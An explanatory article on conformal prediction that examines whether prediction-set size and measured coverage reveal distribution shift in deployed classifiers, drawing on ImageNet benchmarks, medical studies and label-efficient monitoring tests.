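# Conformal prediction set size and coverage as signs of distribution shift

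## What does a conformal prediction set guarantee?

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a prediction set, which is a list of labels in classification or an interval of numbers in regression. The user chooses a target miss rate, written α, such as 0.10, and the method makes the sets just large enough that they leave out the true answer in about that share of cases. It works with any predictive model and needs no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik described an early form of it in 1998.

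The guarantee requires new cases to resemble the labelled cases that determined the size of the sets. Models in everyday use often receive data that don't meet this condition, such as when a hospital takes over a neighbouring clinic's patients or a new strain of an infection appears. Statisticians call such a change distribution shift. Under shift, the sets may grow or shrink, and they may miss the true answer more often than the user agreed to. Researchers have therefore proposed both the size of the sets and their miss rate as signs that a model is getting worse. How useful each sign is depends on what the method fixes in advance and what it lets vary.

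### Building a set

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025), a paper on monitoring deployed models, uses the example of a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from the health record. Suppose such a model gives a probability to each of two labels, "sepsis" and "no sepsis".

In split conformal prediction, the most common variant of the method, the developers train the model on one part of the labelled data and hold back the rest as the calibration set. They choose a nonconformity score, a number that is larger the worse a candidate label fits an input according to the model. They compute this score for each of the n calibration cases with its true label, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the one at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold (the brackets mean rounding up). For a new input, they score every possible label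 and keep each one whose score does not exceed the threshold.

Suppose the score is one minus the probability that the model gives to a label. If a calibration patient developed sepsis and the model gave sepsis a probability of 0.30, the patient's score is 0.70. With 99 calibration patients and α = 0.10, the rank is 100 × 0.90 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.62, the prediction set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.38. A new patient with probabilities of 0.08 for sepsis and 0.92 for no sepsis gets the set {no sepsis}. A patient with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 gets both labels.

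A better model would produce lower scores, which could lower the threshold. If the threshold were 0.30, a label would need a probability of at least 0.70 to be included, so no patient could receive both labels, and the patient with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 would get an empty set. With two labels and this score, an uncertain prediction can therefore produce either a set with both labels or an empty set, depending on the threshold.

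### Why the rate holds

The guarantee assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, even though these depend on one another.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives several proofs of the coverage guarantee, which rest on counting ranks. If the new patient and the 99 calibration cases are exchangeable and no two scores tie, the new patient's score, computed with the true label, is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100. The prediction set contains the true label when this score is at or below the 90th smallest calibration score, which happens exactly when its rank among all 100 scores is 90 or lower. The probability of that is 90/100. With n calibration scores, the probability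 is $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil/(n+1)$, which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n+1). Ties can only raise this probability.

The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the model. A poor model also reaches 90 percent coverage, but with larger sets. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the extreme case: if the scores were random noise, each set would be a random selection of labels, large enough to contain the true label at the required rate. The calibration data must be separate from the training data, however, because a model usually fits its training cases better than new ones, so a threshold computed from them would be too low.

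The same count yields a second tool, the conformal p-value. For a candidate label with score S, it is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge S\}}{n+1},$$

that is, the share of the n + 1 scores, the candidate's own included, that are at least as large as S. A small p-value marks a label that would make the new case stranger than nearly all calibration cases. The prediction set is exactly the set of labels with p > α, and the example shows why. If S is at or below the 90th smallest score, then at least ten calibration scores (the 90th to the 99th) are as large as S or larger, so p is at least 11/100. If S is above it, at most nine are, and p is at most 10/100.

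Under exchangeability, the true label's p-value is equally likely to be 1/100, 2/100, and so on up to 1. Prinster and colleagues use a version that breaks ties at random, which makes p uniform between 0 and 1. A monitor can test for this uniformity, since a run of p-values near zero is evidence against exchangeability. Conformal test martingales accumulate that evidence over time by betting against exchangeability.

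### Choosing a score

Any score gives the same coverage guarantee, but the choice of score strongly affects set size, so it matters when set size is used as a sign of distribution shift.

The score in the sepsis example, one minus the label's probability, is called the probability-threshold score. Angelopoulos and Bates note that it gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard subgroups too rarely and easy ones too often. As a remedy, they offer adaptive prediction sets (APS). The APS score of a label is the sum of the model's probabilities from the most likely label down to and including that one. For example, a model that sorts infections by source might give lung 0.55, urinary tract 0.30, abdomen 0.10 and skin 0.05. The APS scores are then 0.55, 0.85, 0.95 and 1.00, and a threshold of 0.90 gives the set {lung, urinary tract}. Angelopoulos and Bates modify the rule so that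 no set is empty, by also including the label at which the running sum reaches the threshold, which here is the abdomen. This changes the set from two labels to three, so average set sizes are comparable over time only if the score and the rule stay the same.

In regression, the basic score is the absolute residual, the distance between the true value and the model's prediction. The interval is the prediction plus or minus the threshold. If the threshold is fixed, the interval has the same width for every input, so its width cannot signal distribution shift. Dividing the residual by an estimate of the noise at each input gives intervals that are wider where the estimate is higher. Conformalized quantile regression starts from estimated lower and upper quantiles and moves both ends outward or inward by the same amount, so its intervals also vary in width.

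### What the average leaves out

The guarantee concerns marginal coverage, the share of sets that contain the truth, averaged over all inputs. Coverage can therefore be poor for some groups, as Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate with group A, which is 90 percent of the population, and group B, which is 10 percent. Sets that always contain the truth in group A and never in group B have 90 percent coverage, and the rank argument does not exclude this. A 90 percent set also does not mean a 90 percent chance of containing the truth for a particular patient. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee that for every possible input and still give useful sets.

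The 90 percent is also an average over calibration sets. A clinic calibrates once and then uses that threshold for months, and Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, object that the usual guarantee fits a clinic that recalibrates on fresh data each time. The objection is correct, and for independent draws and scores without ties its size is known exactly. Vovk worked out the distribution in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012). Only ranks matter, so one may treat the calibration scores as n uniform draws between 0 and 1. The long-run coverage of the threshold at rank k is then the k-th smallest of those draws, which follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. For α = 0.10 this gives:

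| Calibration cases | Rank of threshold | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.909 | 0.083 | 20% |
| 30 | 28 | 0.903 | 0.052 | 15% |
| 100 | 91 | 0.901 | 0.030 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 0.900 | 0.009 | practically none |

About two in three hospitals that calibrate on 100 patients would have true coverage between 87 and 93 percent. With 1,000 patients, the range would be 89 to 91 percent, which is why Angelopoulos and Bates recommend roughly 1,000 cases. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) gives an example with 30 calibration cases, where about 4 percent of calibration sets give coverage below 80 percent. The law also holds on real images. Kladny and colleagues classified patches of colon tissue into nine types. With ten calibration images, 19 percent of their sets gave less than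 85 percent coverage, close to the 20 percent in the table. With 200 images, the shortfall disappeared.

A hospital that measures 87 percent coverage in its first month, against a target of 90, may have drawn an unlucky calibration set. With a fixed threshold, that offset lasts as long as the data distribution stays the same, so a later fall from 87 is better evidence of drift than the initial distance from 90. Measurement adds its own noise, as Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*. A coverage estimate from 100 labelled patients has a standard error of about three percentage points even when the true coverage is 90 percent. An operator who wants to be fairly sure of 90 percent coverage with the one calibration set at hand can set the target miss rate slightly below 10 percent. The required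 margin shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the calibration set's size.

### When the data change

The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the new ones are exchangeable. If they are not, 90 percent coverage is no longer guaranteed, and the actual coverage depends on how the data have changed.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels does not. For example, the sepsis model might receive records from more young adults while the risk at each age stays the same. Under label shift, the class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not. Sepsis might become twice as common during an outbreak, for instance, while the records of septic patients look the same as before. Under concept shift, the relation between inputs and labels changes. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a new microbial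 strain that is especially severe in children, so that a child's record that used to indicate low risk now indicates high risk.

A shift is harmful if it raises the error or miss rate beyond a tolerance the operator has stated, for example from 10 percent to more than 12 percent, and benign if it does not. Covariate shifts can be of either kind. In the simulations of Prinster and colleagues, a mild shift towards younger patients is benign, because the training data contain plenty of them and their risk is easier to predict. A shift towards patients much older than any in the training data is harmful.

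The two-group example shows how a covariate shift can lower coverage even though every individual prediction is as good as before. Coverage falls from 90 to 60 percent if group B grows from 10 to 40 percent of the population, and rises if B shrinks. If the change in the mix can be estimated, weighting the calibration scores by likelihood ratios can correct for it.

Real shifts are rarely this pure. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five classifiers for chronic kidney disease on records from a hospital in Vellore, India, where 62.5 percent of the patients had the disease. Eniolade then tested them on 97 patients from Boston, of whom 23.7 percent had it. The target coverage was 90 percent. The classifiers reached 80 to 98 percent on held-out patients from Vellore, but only 21 to 25 percent in Boston. The average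 set in Boston still held one label or fewer, and for one classifier it held 0.47, so more than half of the patients received an empty set. Seven of the 24 input features were missing from the Boston data, and Eniolade filled them with typical values from Vellore. The study is small and cannot separate label shift from the effect of the missing features, but a drop of more than 55 points is far larger than an unlucky calibration set of 60 patients could cause.

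The Boston figures include both possible warning signs, set size and coverage. Set size depends only on the input, the model and the threshold, so an operator can compute it when a patient arrives, without knowing whether the patient has the disease. For the same reason, a concept shift that doesn't change the inputs doesn't change any of the sets. Coverage drops when more sets miss the true label, but an operator can measure it only after someone has established the true labels, which in a hospital may take days or never happen.

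## Does the average set size grow when a model gets worse?

When predictions get worse on shifted data, some models produce larger sets, but others produce sets of the same size or smaller, even as their coverage falls sharply. A hospital can compute set size without true labels, so if sets always grew when predictions got worse, the hospital could detect the decline from a rising average long before the labels came in.

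### Three outputs under one threshold

Suppose the calibration data produced a threshold of 0.80 on the probability-threshold score, which is one minus the label's probability. The prediction set then includes every label with a probability of at least 0.2. If the hospital keeps this threshold fixed after the data change, the size of each set depends only on the model's probabilities.

Suppose the model that sorts infections by source normally gives one source a probability of about 0.85, so most sets hold one label. For patients with unusual records, its output may flatten to 0.40 for lung, 0.35 for urinary tract and 0.25 for abdomen. All three pass the cutoff, so the set grows to three labels. Operators hope for this behaviour, which also protects coverage because the set contains the true source whichever of the three it is.

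The model may instead give lung 0.95, urinary tract 0.03 and abdomen 0.02 for a patient whose infection is in the abdomen. The set is {lung}, which misses the true site but is the same size as the set for a patient whom the model classifies correctly with the same confidence. If a shift turns correct answers into equally confident wrong ones, the average set size does not change.

A model with ten classes may also give each class a probability of 0.10. This is the most uncertain output possible, but no label reaches the 0.2 cutoff, so the set is empty and the average set size falls. Because the probabilities sum to one, at most five labels can reach the cutoff. If the model spreads its probability evenly over more and more classes, the set grows to five labels and then becomes empty at six classes, when each has a probability of 0.167.

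More accurate models have a lower ceiling on set size, because calibration gives them a higher cutoff. When the cutoff is above 0.5, as in the sepsis example, a set can hold at most one label. If the model's accuracy exceeds the target coverage, calibration forces some sets to be empty. *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2024) includes a model that classified 98.5 percent of the images in a ten-class benchmark correctly. At a target coverage of 95 percent, its sets held 0.95 labels on average.

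The average set size rises when the model spreads its probability over a few labels that each stay above the cutoff. It stays flat when the model is as confident on the new data as it was on the calibration data, whether or not its predictions are correct. It falls when the model spreads its probability so thinly that no label reaches the cutoff. It also falls when the model becomes more confident, because fewer second and third labels reach the cutoff.

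### What happened on shifted photographs

The largest body of evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and from several variants built to test image models on changed data. In *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, Kasa and Taylor (2023) tested two ResNets, which are convolutional networks, and four transformers, two ViTs and two DeiTs. They set each threshold on half of ImageNet's validation images for a target coverage of 90 percent and applied it unchanged to the variants. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 new photographs collected by the original procedure. ImageNet-R has 30,000 drawings, cartoons and other renditions. ImageNet-A has 7,500 natural photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. ImageNet-C adds corruptions such as noise and blur to the original images.

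Kasa and Taylor concluded that coverage falls and sets grow under shift, across all the methods and model families they tried. *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (Kasa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a later study by the same group, supports this for ResNet-50. The model's prediction sets contained the true label for 81 percent of images in ImageNet-V2, 50 percent in ImageNet-R and 3 percent in ImageNet-A. The sets averaged 2.5, 3.4 and 3.4 labels respectively, compared with about two on the original images. An operator watching this average would have noticed a change, but could not have told from it whether the sets were missing half of the true labels or nearly all of them, because the average was the same on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

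The 3 percent comes from images that the makers of ImageNet-A chose to make this network fail, and the larger ResNet-152 reached 18 percent on them. The set size of 3.4 is also uncertain, since another comparison in the same paper lists 1.5 labels for the same model and images. Neither point supports using set size to measure harm, since 1.5 labels would be fewer than on the original photographs.

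Kasa and Taylor's detailed results also contradict their summary. On ImageNet-R, all four transformers gave smaller sets on average than on the original images, while their coverage dropped to between 51 and 58 percent. The average set size for the larger ViT model, ViT-B, fell from 1.19 labels to 0.95, so at least one image in twenty must have received an empty set. The table below gives the average set size for two of the six models, with coverage in brackets. RAPS is a variant of the APS score.

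| Model | Images | Probability threshold | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Original | 2.05 (89.9%) | 9.06 (89.9%) | 3.78 (89.9%) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-V2 | 2.46 (80.9%) | 15.80 (86.3%) | 2.25 (76.6%) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-R | 3.37 (50.4%) | 26.55 (71.0%) | 3.49 (48.9%) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-A | 3.08 (2.9%) | 16.13 (20.3%) | 3.08 (2.0%) |
| ViT-B | Original | 1.19 (90.0%) | 4.64 (90.0%) | 1.54 (89.9%) |
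| ViT-B | ImageNet-V2 | 1.22 (80.5%) | 9.10 (87.7%) | 1.89 (84.3%) |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-R | 0.95 (58.1%) | 27.47 (83.6%) | 3.20 (67.9%) |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-A | 1.20 (48.6%) | 16.39 (80.3%) | 3.13 (63.6%) |

Kasa and Taylor also give accuracy and set size for four kinds of corruption, which makes eight collections of images per model. Across these eight, the correlation between accuracy and average set size under the probability threshold is about −0.8 for ResNet-50 and about +0.35 for ViT-B. For ResNet-50, lower accuracy goes with larger sets, as an alarm based on set size requires. For ViT-B, the relation is weak, and lower accuracy tends to go with smaller sets. Eight points are few, but they agree with the ceiling argument, since ViT-B is the more accurate model and its sets have little room to grow.

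### Scores that react and scores that do not

APS scores are running sums of the model's probabilities, which changes the result for one of the three example outputs. With a threshold of 0.90 and no empty sets allowed, the flattened output (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) still gives three labels and the confident error (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) still gives one wrong label, but the ten classes at 0.10 each now give nine labels instead of none. APS sets therefore keep growing as the model's probability spreads out, which explains the large numbers in the table.

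RAPS is APS with a penalty on every label beyond a certain rank. The penalty is meant to make sets smaller, and it also limits how far they can grow under shift. With ResNet-50, RAPS gave smaller sets on all three variants than on the original images, while coverage fell from 90 percent to 77, 49 and 2 percent.

Growth under APS has two drawbacks as a measure of harm. It doesn't rank the shifts correctly: ResNet-50's sets contained the true label far less often on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet-R, yet they were smaller on ImageNet-A. More fundamentally, the extra labels keep coverage up, so the largest increases in size can go with the smallest losses in coverage. For example, Fillioux and colleagues used image models already pretrained on very large collections, fitted a final classification layer to each ImageNet variant, and took the conformal threshold from the original ImageNet. For the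 model DINOv2-B on ImageNet-A, APS sets grew from 7.5 labels to 25.3 and coverage held at 90 percent. Sets under the probability threshold grew only from 1.36 to 1.63, and coverage fell to 65 percent.

Under APS, the direction of the change in set size can also be misleading. For CLIP, a model trained on image-caption pairs, Fillioux and colleagues found that APS sets shrank from 9.5 to 6.8 labels on ImageNet-V2 as coverage fell to 86 percent. On ImageNet-R, the sets grew to 11.9 labels and coverage rose to 93 percent.

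In the same study, accuracy and average set size under the probability threshold correlate at between −0.93 and −0.97, depending on the benchmark, across eleven models on unshifted data. Each model had its own threshold, calibrated on data like the test data to keep coverage at its target, so weaker models needed larger sets to reach that target. If the data shift and the threshold stays fixed, coverage can fall, and a loss of accuracy may lower coverage without changing set size. The correlation therefore shows that set size is a good way to compare freshly calibrated models, but it gives little reason to expect sets to grow as a model with a fixed threshold gets worse.

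Temperature scaling can also change APS set sizes when the data stay the same. It divides a model's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities, usually so that the model's stated confidence matches its observed accuracy. When Fillioux and colleagues applied a constant of 1.1 and recalibrated, the average APS set size of DINOv2-B grew from 7.5 to 10.5 labels on the same images. An operator who installs a model update that includes temperature scaling should restart the baseline, or the monitor will report drift that did not happen.

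### Building the model's uncertainty into the sets

Kasa and colleagues regard the steadiness of threshold sets as a defect, because users expect larger sets when the model is less certain. Their remedy draws on the entropy of the model's output,

$$h(x) = -\sum_{y} \pi(x)_y \log \pi(x)_y,$$

where π(x)_y is the probability that the model gives to label y for input x. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability, and it is largest when all labels have equal shares. Across their datasets, average entropy was higher where the model gave the true label a lower probability, so it carries some information about the shift without any labels.

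Entropy-scaled conformal prediction first computes the entropy of every output on the new, unlabelled data. For a target coverage of 90 percent, it takes the 90th percentile of these values, u, then multiplies every probability by u and compares the result with the old cutoff. This is equivalent to dividing the cutoff by u. If u is below one, the probabilities stay as they are, so sets never become smaller than before.

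Suppose the cutoff is 0.2 and a fifth of the new outputs spread their probability evenly over ten classes. Each of these has an entropy of log 10, or 2.30, which is then the 90th percentile of entropy. Scaling by this value raises each label's 0.10 to 0.23, so the empty set becomes a set of all ten labels. For the confident error, scaling raises the second label only from 0.03 to 0.07, which is below the cutoff, so the set still holds one wrong label.

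Kasa and colleagues also tried a stronger version that multiplies by u squared. With ResNet-50, it raised coverage on ImageNet-V2 from 81 to 91 percent, while the average set grew from 2.5 to 7.6 labels. On ImageNet-R, coverage rose from 50 to 72 percent and sets grew from 3.4 to 23.3 labels. On ImageNet-A, coverage rose from 3 to 27 percent and sets grew from 3.4 to 15.1 labels. On satellite images, where the plain method had already covered 87 percent, the squared version overshot to 96 percent and sets grew from 6.2 to 15.3 labels. The scaling carries no coverage guarantee, because entropy may not rise by the amount needed to restore the lost coverage.

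A further variant updates the model on the unlabelled data to lower its entropy, then applies the scaling. This raised coverage on ImageNet-R to 80 percent with an average set size of 16.1 labels, and on streams whose corruption keeps changing it comes close to online methods that need every true label. On ImageNet-R, the update without the scaling raised coverage from 50 to 62 percent while the average set shrank from 3.4 to 3.0 labels, so here a smaller average went with a better model.

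The sets grow with the shift because the method uses entropy to scale them. An operator who wants a warning but does not need larger sets can plot u directly.

### Two attempts on medical data

Eniolade's kidney-disease study, in which coverage collapsed on patients from Boston, shows how set size behaves when a classifier has only two labels. The table compares the held-out patients from Vellore with those from Boston.

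| Classifier | Average size, Vellore | Coverage, Vellore | Average size, Boston | Coverage, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.07 | 80% | 1.00 | 24% |
| Random forest | 0.97 | 97% | 0.80 | 21% |
| XGBoost | 0.97 | 97% | 0.47 | 23% |
| Support vector machine | 0.92 | 92% | 0.94 | 22% |
| Naive Bayes | 1.00 | 98% | 0.99 | 25% |

An alarm triggered by larger sets would have missed the failure of all five classifiers. Only the support vector machine's average set size rose, by the equivalent of one extra label for each of about two patients out of 97. Logistic regression gave every Boston patient exactly one label, and about three in four of those labels were wrong. In Vellore, it had given four patients both labels, so someone who read single-label sets as a sign of confidence would have judged the model to be performing better in Boston.

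The share of empty sets was a usable signal for random forest and XGBoost, rising from 3 percent to 20 percent and 53 percent, respectively. A monitor that counted empty sets, or that treated a fall in average set size as seriously as a rise, would have flagged both models.

The Boston group is a demonstration extract from a hospital database, which its publishers released for testing software. It has only 97 patients, so the small changes in set size for the support vector machine and naive Bayes could easily be due to chance.

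In *Estimating Test Performance for AI Medical Devices under Distribution Shift*, Lu, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate a model's accuracy at a new hospital from its outputs alone, which is more ambitious than detecting a shift. They started from the intuition that hard cases get large sets, but instead of counting labels, they averaged the probabilities of the labels in each image's prediction set. The mean of these averages over all images is the estimated accuracy. If every set holds only the top label, the estimate equals the model's average confidence. They tried two ways of choosing the conformal level, one based on the accuracy on the original data and one on the average confidence on the new data.

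The tests covered skin photographs, mammograms, tissue slides and ordinary photographs, with seven shifts in total, such as a change of scanner or hospital. For the network with the fullest results, one of the two conformal estimates of accuracy had the smallest average error in five of the seven shifts, but the errors were still large. When mammograms came from a different scanner, true accuracy dropped 19 points, from 70 to 51 percent, and the best estimate was off by 24 points.

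Temperature scaling cut most errors sharply, and simpler methods then came first in six of the seven shifts. These methods compare the model's top probabilities on old and new data or count how many outputs exceed a confidence threshold. The conformal estimate's earlier advantage came mainly from making up for badly calibrated probabilities. Lu and colleagues point out that buyers of commercial devices may not have the raw outputs that temperature scaling needs, so the conformal estimate may still be the better choice for them.

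### What a rise shows, and what a flat line hides

If the model and the threshold have stayed the same and the average set size has changed by more than sampling noise, the inputs must have changed, whether the average rose or fell. But the change in size does not show whether the model got worse. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), a study of monitors for question-answering systems, describes language-model answer sets that shrank through harmful shifts. CLIP's sets grew on ImageNet-R, but its coverage improved, so that shift did not raise the miss rate.

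A flat average set size is weak evidence that a model has not gotten worse, because the average can stay flat under a concept shift or a shift that replaces correct confident predictions with wrong ones. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a more general limit. The proof holds fixed everything that an observer without labels can see and changes the thresholds that the true classes need. No label-free rule can therefore recover those thresholds for every possible shift, whether it uses set size, entropy or average confidence.

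The average can also stay the same when changes in set size cancel out. If half of the sets become empty and the other half grow from one label to two, the mean is still one. Plotting the shares of empty, single-label and larger sets reveals such changes and needs no extra data. A steady average is even harder to interpret if the threshold changes. Pseudo-calibration, the subject of *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026), recomputes the threshold from labels that the model predicts on the new data, so the average set size can stay the same even if the model's probabilities have changed.

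Even when the average set size changes, the change may be small compared with the loss of coverage. ViT-B's average went from 1.19 to 1.22 labels on ImageNet-V2, while its coverage fell by nearly ten points. If set sizes have a standard deviation of about 0.6 (an assumed value, for illustration), an operator would need about 1,600 unlabelled images for the change in size to reach two standard errors, but only about 40 labelled images for the fall in coverage to do so. Labelled images are far more informative per case, but collecting 1,600 unlabelled ones may still be quicker where unlabelled cases are plentiful and labels take months.

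### Does counting labels add anything to confidence or entropy?

Set size under a fixed threshold is the number of the model's probabilities that pass a cutoff. It is computed from those probabilities, so it can't contain any information about the data beyond what they contain. Average confidence and entropy use the same probabilities without reducing each one to pass or fail. Conformal calibration adds the cutoff, which it derives from labelled data and a stated miss rate.

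Theory and experiment both link set size to entropy as long as the data stay exchangeable. Zhang (2026) proves in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* that when a model receives extra information about each case, the reduction in set size lies between two generalized measures of information, up to errors from the model and the finite calibration set. This result justifies treating smaller sets as more informative but doesn't address detecting shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares set size with entropy for two image networks, computing entropy by running each network many times with random parts switched off. Set size rose steadily with entropy for the network based on VGG16, but the relation was unclear for GoogLeNet.

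Set size discards information that could serve as an early warning, because with K classes it can take at most K + 1 values (Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*). If the miss rate α is 0.05 and the second-largest conformal p-value rises from 0.01 one month to 0.04 the next, the set holds one label both times, although a second label has come much closer to entering it. Chau and colleagues therefore work with the p-values of all labels. These can be summarized by the second-largest p-value or by fuzziness, which is the sum of all p-values except the largest. The sum of all the p-values equals the set size averaged over all miss rates between 0 and 1, because a label belongs to the set for every miss rate below its p-value.

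In classification experiments by Chau and colleagues, such summaries often ranked inputs better than set size at a single miss rate did, both for deciding when to withhold a prediction and for detecting shift. Whether they also beat summaries of the plain probabilities depended on the task and the score, so an operator with access to the probabilities has no general reason to prefer the conformal version. The summaries are even less useful in regression. Chau and colleagues prove that, for common constructions, they take the same value for every input, even if the interval widths differ. To build the summaries, Chau and colleagues also raise the largest p-value to one, which removes the warning that an empty set would have given. They suggest reporting the original largest p-value separately.

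The coarseness of set size matters most when there are few classes, as *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) notes for astronomical images. It also reports conformal confidence, the coverage level at which a set grows from one label to two, because this measure varies continuously. For the two-label sepsis model, set size could only be zero, one or two, so a monitor based on it would react late to a gradual decline in confidence.

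Set size does help to pick out the doubtful cases within a batch. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) sorts the images of ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings, by the size of their APS sets for three families of models trained on images and captions. Sets with more than 100 labels contained the true label in only 59 to 85 percent of cases, against a target of 90, while single-label sets came close to the target or exceeded it. The largest sets were few, and coverage did not fall steadily with size, but a hospital could reasonably send cases with such large sets to a doctor first. This rule can miss errors, as in the kidney-disease results, where most single-label sets were wrong.

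## How can coverage be checked when labels are late or missing?

A coverage check needs true labels, which may arrive weeks after the prediction or only for some patients. A random sample of a few hundred labels is enough to detect a fall in coverage of five or ten percentage points, but detecting smaller falls takes many more. Without labels, no method can measure coverage unless it assumes something about how the data have changed.

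### How many labels a check needs

Suppose a hospital has a target coverage of 90 percent and obtains the true diagnosis for 200 randomly chosen patients. If coverage is still 90 percent, it should find about 20 misses. The number varies by chance, and the standard error of the measured coverage is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{200}} \approx 0.021.$$

If the hospital finds 30 misses, its measured coverage is 85 percent, about 2.4 standard errors below the target. If true coverage were still at the target, fewer than 2 percent of samples would give a result this low.

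Detecting a true fall to 85 percent is harder than this suggests, because measured coverage then varies around 85 percent. If the hospital raises an alarm whenever measured coverage is below 86.5 percent, it will get a false alarm in about 5 percent of samples and detect the fall in about seven samples out of ten. To detect it in eight out of ten, the hospital needs about 250 labels. A fall to 80 percent needs only about 70, but a fall to 88 percent needs about 1,500. A hospital that wants the same assurance for each diagnosis needs that many labels per diagnosis.

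Coverage also varies from one calibration set to the next. With m labelled cases from deployment and n calibration cases, the two sources of variation combine to a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)\left(\frac{1}{m}+\frac{1}{n}\right)}.$$

The table shows the effect for 200 deployment labels.

| Calibration cases | Standard error | Fall from 90 to 85 percent, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
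| 100 | 0.037 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 0.030 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.023 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.021 | 2.3 |

Comparing later results with the coverage measured just after launch removes the effect of an unlucky calibration set. But this baseline has sampling error too, and a baseline of 200 labels leaves the same standard error, 0.030, as a calibration set of 200. Either way, the hospital needs plenty of labelled data from before the shift.

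### Late labels and selective labels

Suppose a hospital admits 20 patients a day, confirms each diagnosis two weeks after admission, and tracks coverage over the latest 200 labels, with an alarm at 86.5 percent. If coverage drops overnight from 90 to 85 percent, the first affected labels arrive two weeks later. They take ten days to fill the window, and average coverage reaches the alarm line after about seven. The alarm therefore comes about three weeks after the drop, when the hospital has admitted 420 more patients and made about 21 extra misses. A window of 50 labels would fill with new patients in two and a half days, but its standard error is 0.042, so a five-point fall would be only 1.2 standard errors.

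Label delays can also bias the coverage estimate. A blood culture might confirm sepsis within days, while the hospital rules it out only at discharge. The newest labels then include too many septic patients. The hospital can avoid this by grouping patients by admission date and waiting until nearly everyone in a group has a label, which delays the check.

A worse bias arises if doctors order the confirming test mainly when the model is unsure. Of 1,000 patients, say 800 get a set with one label and 200 get a set with both labels, "sepsis" and "no sepsis", which always contains the true label. If a shift lowers the coverage of the single-label sets from 88 to 78 percent, overall coverage falls from 90 to 82 percent. If doctors test 10 percent of the single-label patients and 90 percent of the others, they collect 80 labels from the first group and 180 from the second. Coverage among these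 260 patients is 93 percent, so the hospital would wrongly conclude that coverage was higher than promised.

Survey statisticians correct for this by weighting each labelled patient by one over that patient's probability of being tested. Here the weighting recovers the true figure of 82 percent. But the estimate depends heavily on 80 patients, so its standard error is about 3.7 points, compared with 2.4 points for 260 patients chosen at random. The correction also fails if doctors decide whom to test using information missing from the records, such as how ill a patient looks, or if some kinds of patient are never tested. A hospital can avoid the problem by testing a small random sample of patients regardless of the model's output.

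### Checking every week without false alarms

If an operator runs a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate on a fresh sample each week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93 percent. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) presents a test that avoids this problem, so an operator can run it after every new label. It raises an alarm only if the model's average loss has risen by more than a stated tolerance.

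To track coverage, the operator sets the loss to one for a miss and zero otherwise. Labelled cases from before deployment give an upper confidence bound U on the original miss rate. The labels that arrive in deployment give a lower confidence bound L on the current miss rate, which the operator updates with each label. The alarm goes off when

$$L > U + \varepsilon,$$

where ε is the tolerance. L comes from a confidence sequence, which is a series of bounds with a small total probability that any of them is ever wrong. Podkopaev and Ramdas compared it with an ordinary bound on simulated coin flips with a known mean. The ordinary bound had an error rate of 10 percent for a single look, but the chance that it had been wrong at some point quickly rose above that as the looks accumulated. The confidence sequence stayed within 10 percent.

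If U and L each have a 2.5 percent chance of error, the chance of ever raising an alarm about a benign shift is at most 5 percent. The test requires no assumption about the type of shift, and the data can keep drifting as long as the cases are independent. Labels can arrive late or in batches, but if they arrive selectively, the test tracks the miss rate of only the labelled patients.

This protection increases the number of labels needed. In one of the simulations, with 1,000 labelled cases from before deployment, U was about 2.5 points above the measured loss. With the same margin, a measured miss rate of 10 percent and a tolerance of 5 points, L has to exceed 17.5 percent. A fall in coverage to 85 percent is within the tolerance. A fall to 80 percent is harmful, but an ordinary bound would need about 1,000 labels to show it, and a confidence sequence would need more. With a tolerance of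 2 points, the ordinary bound would need only about 200 labels for the same fall.

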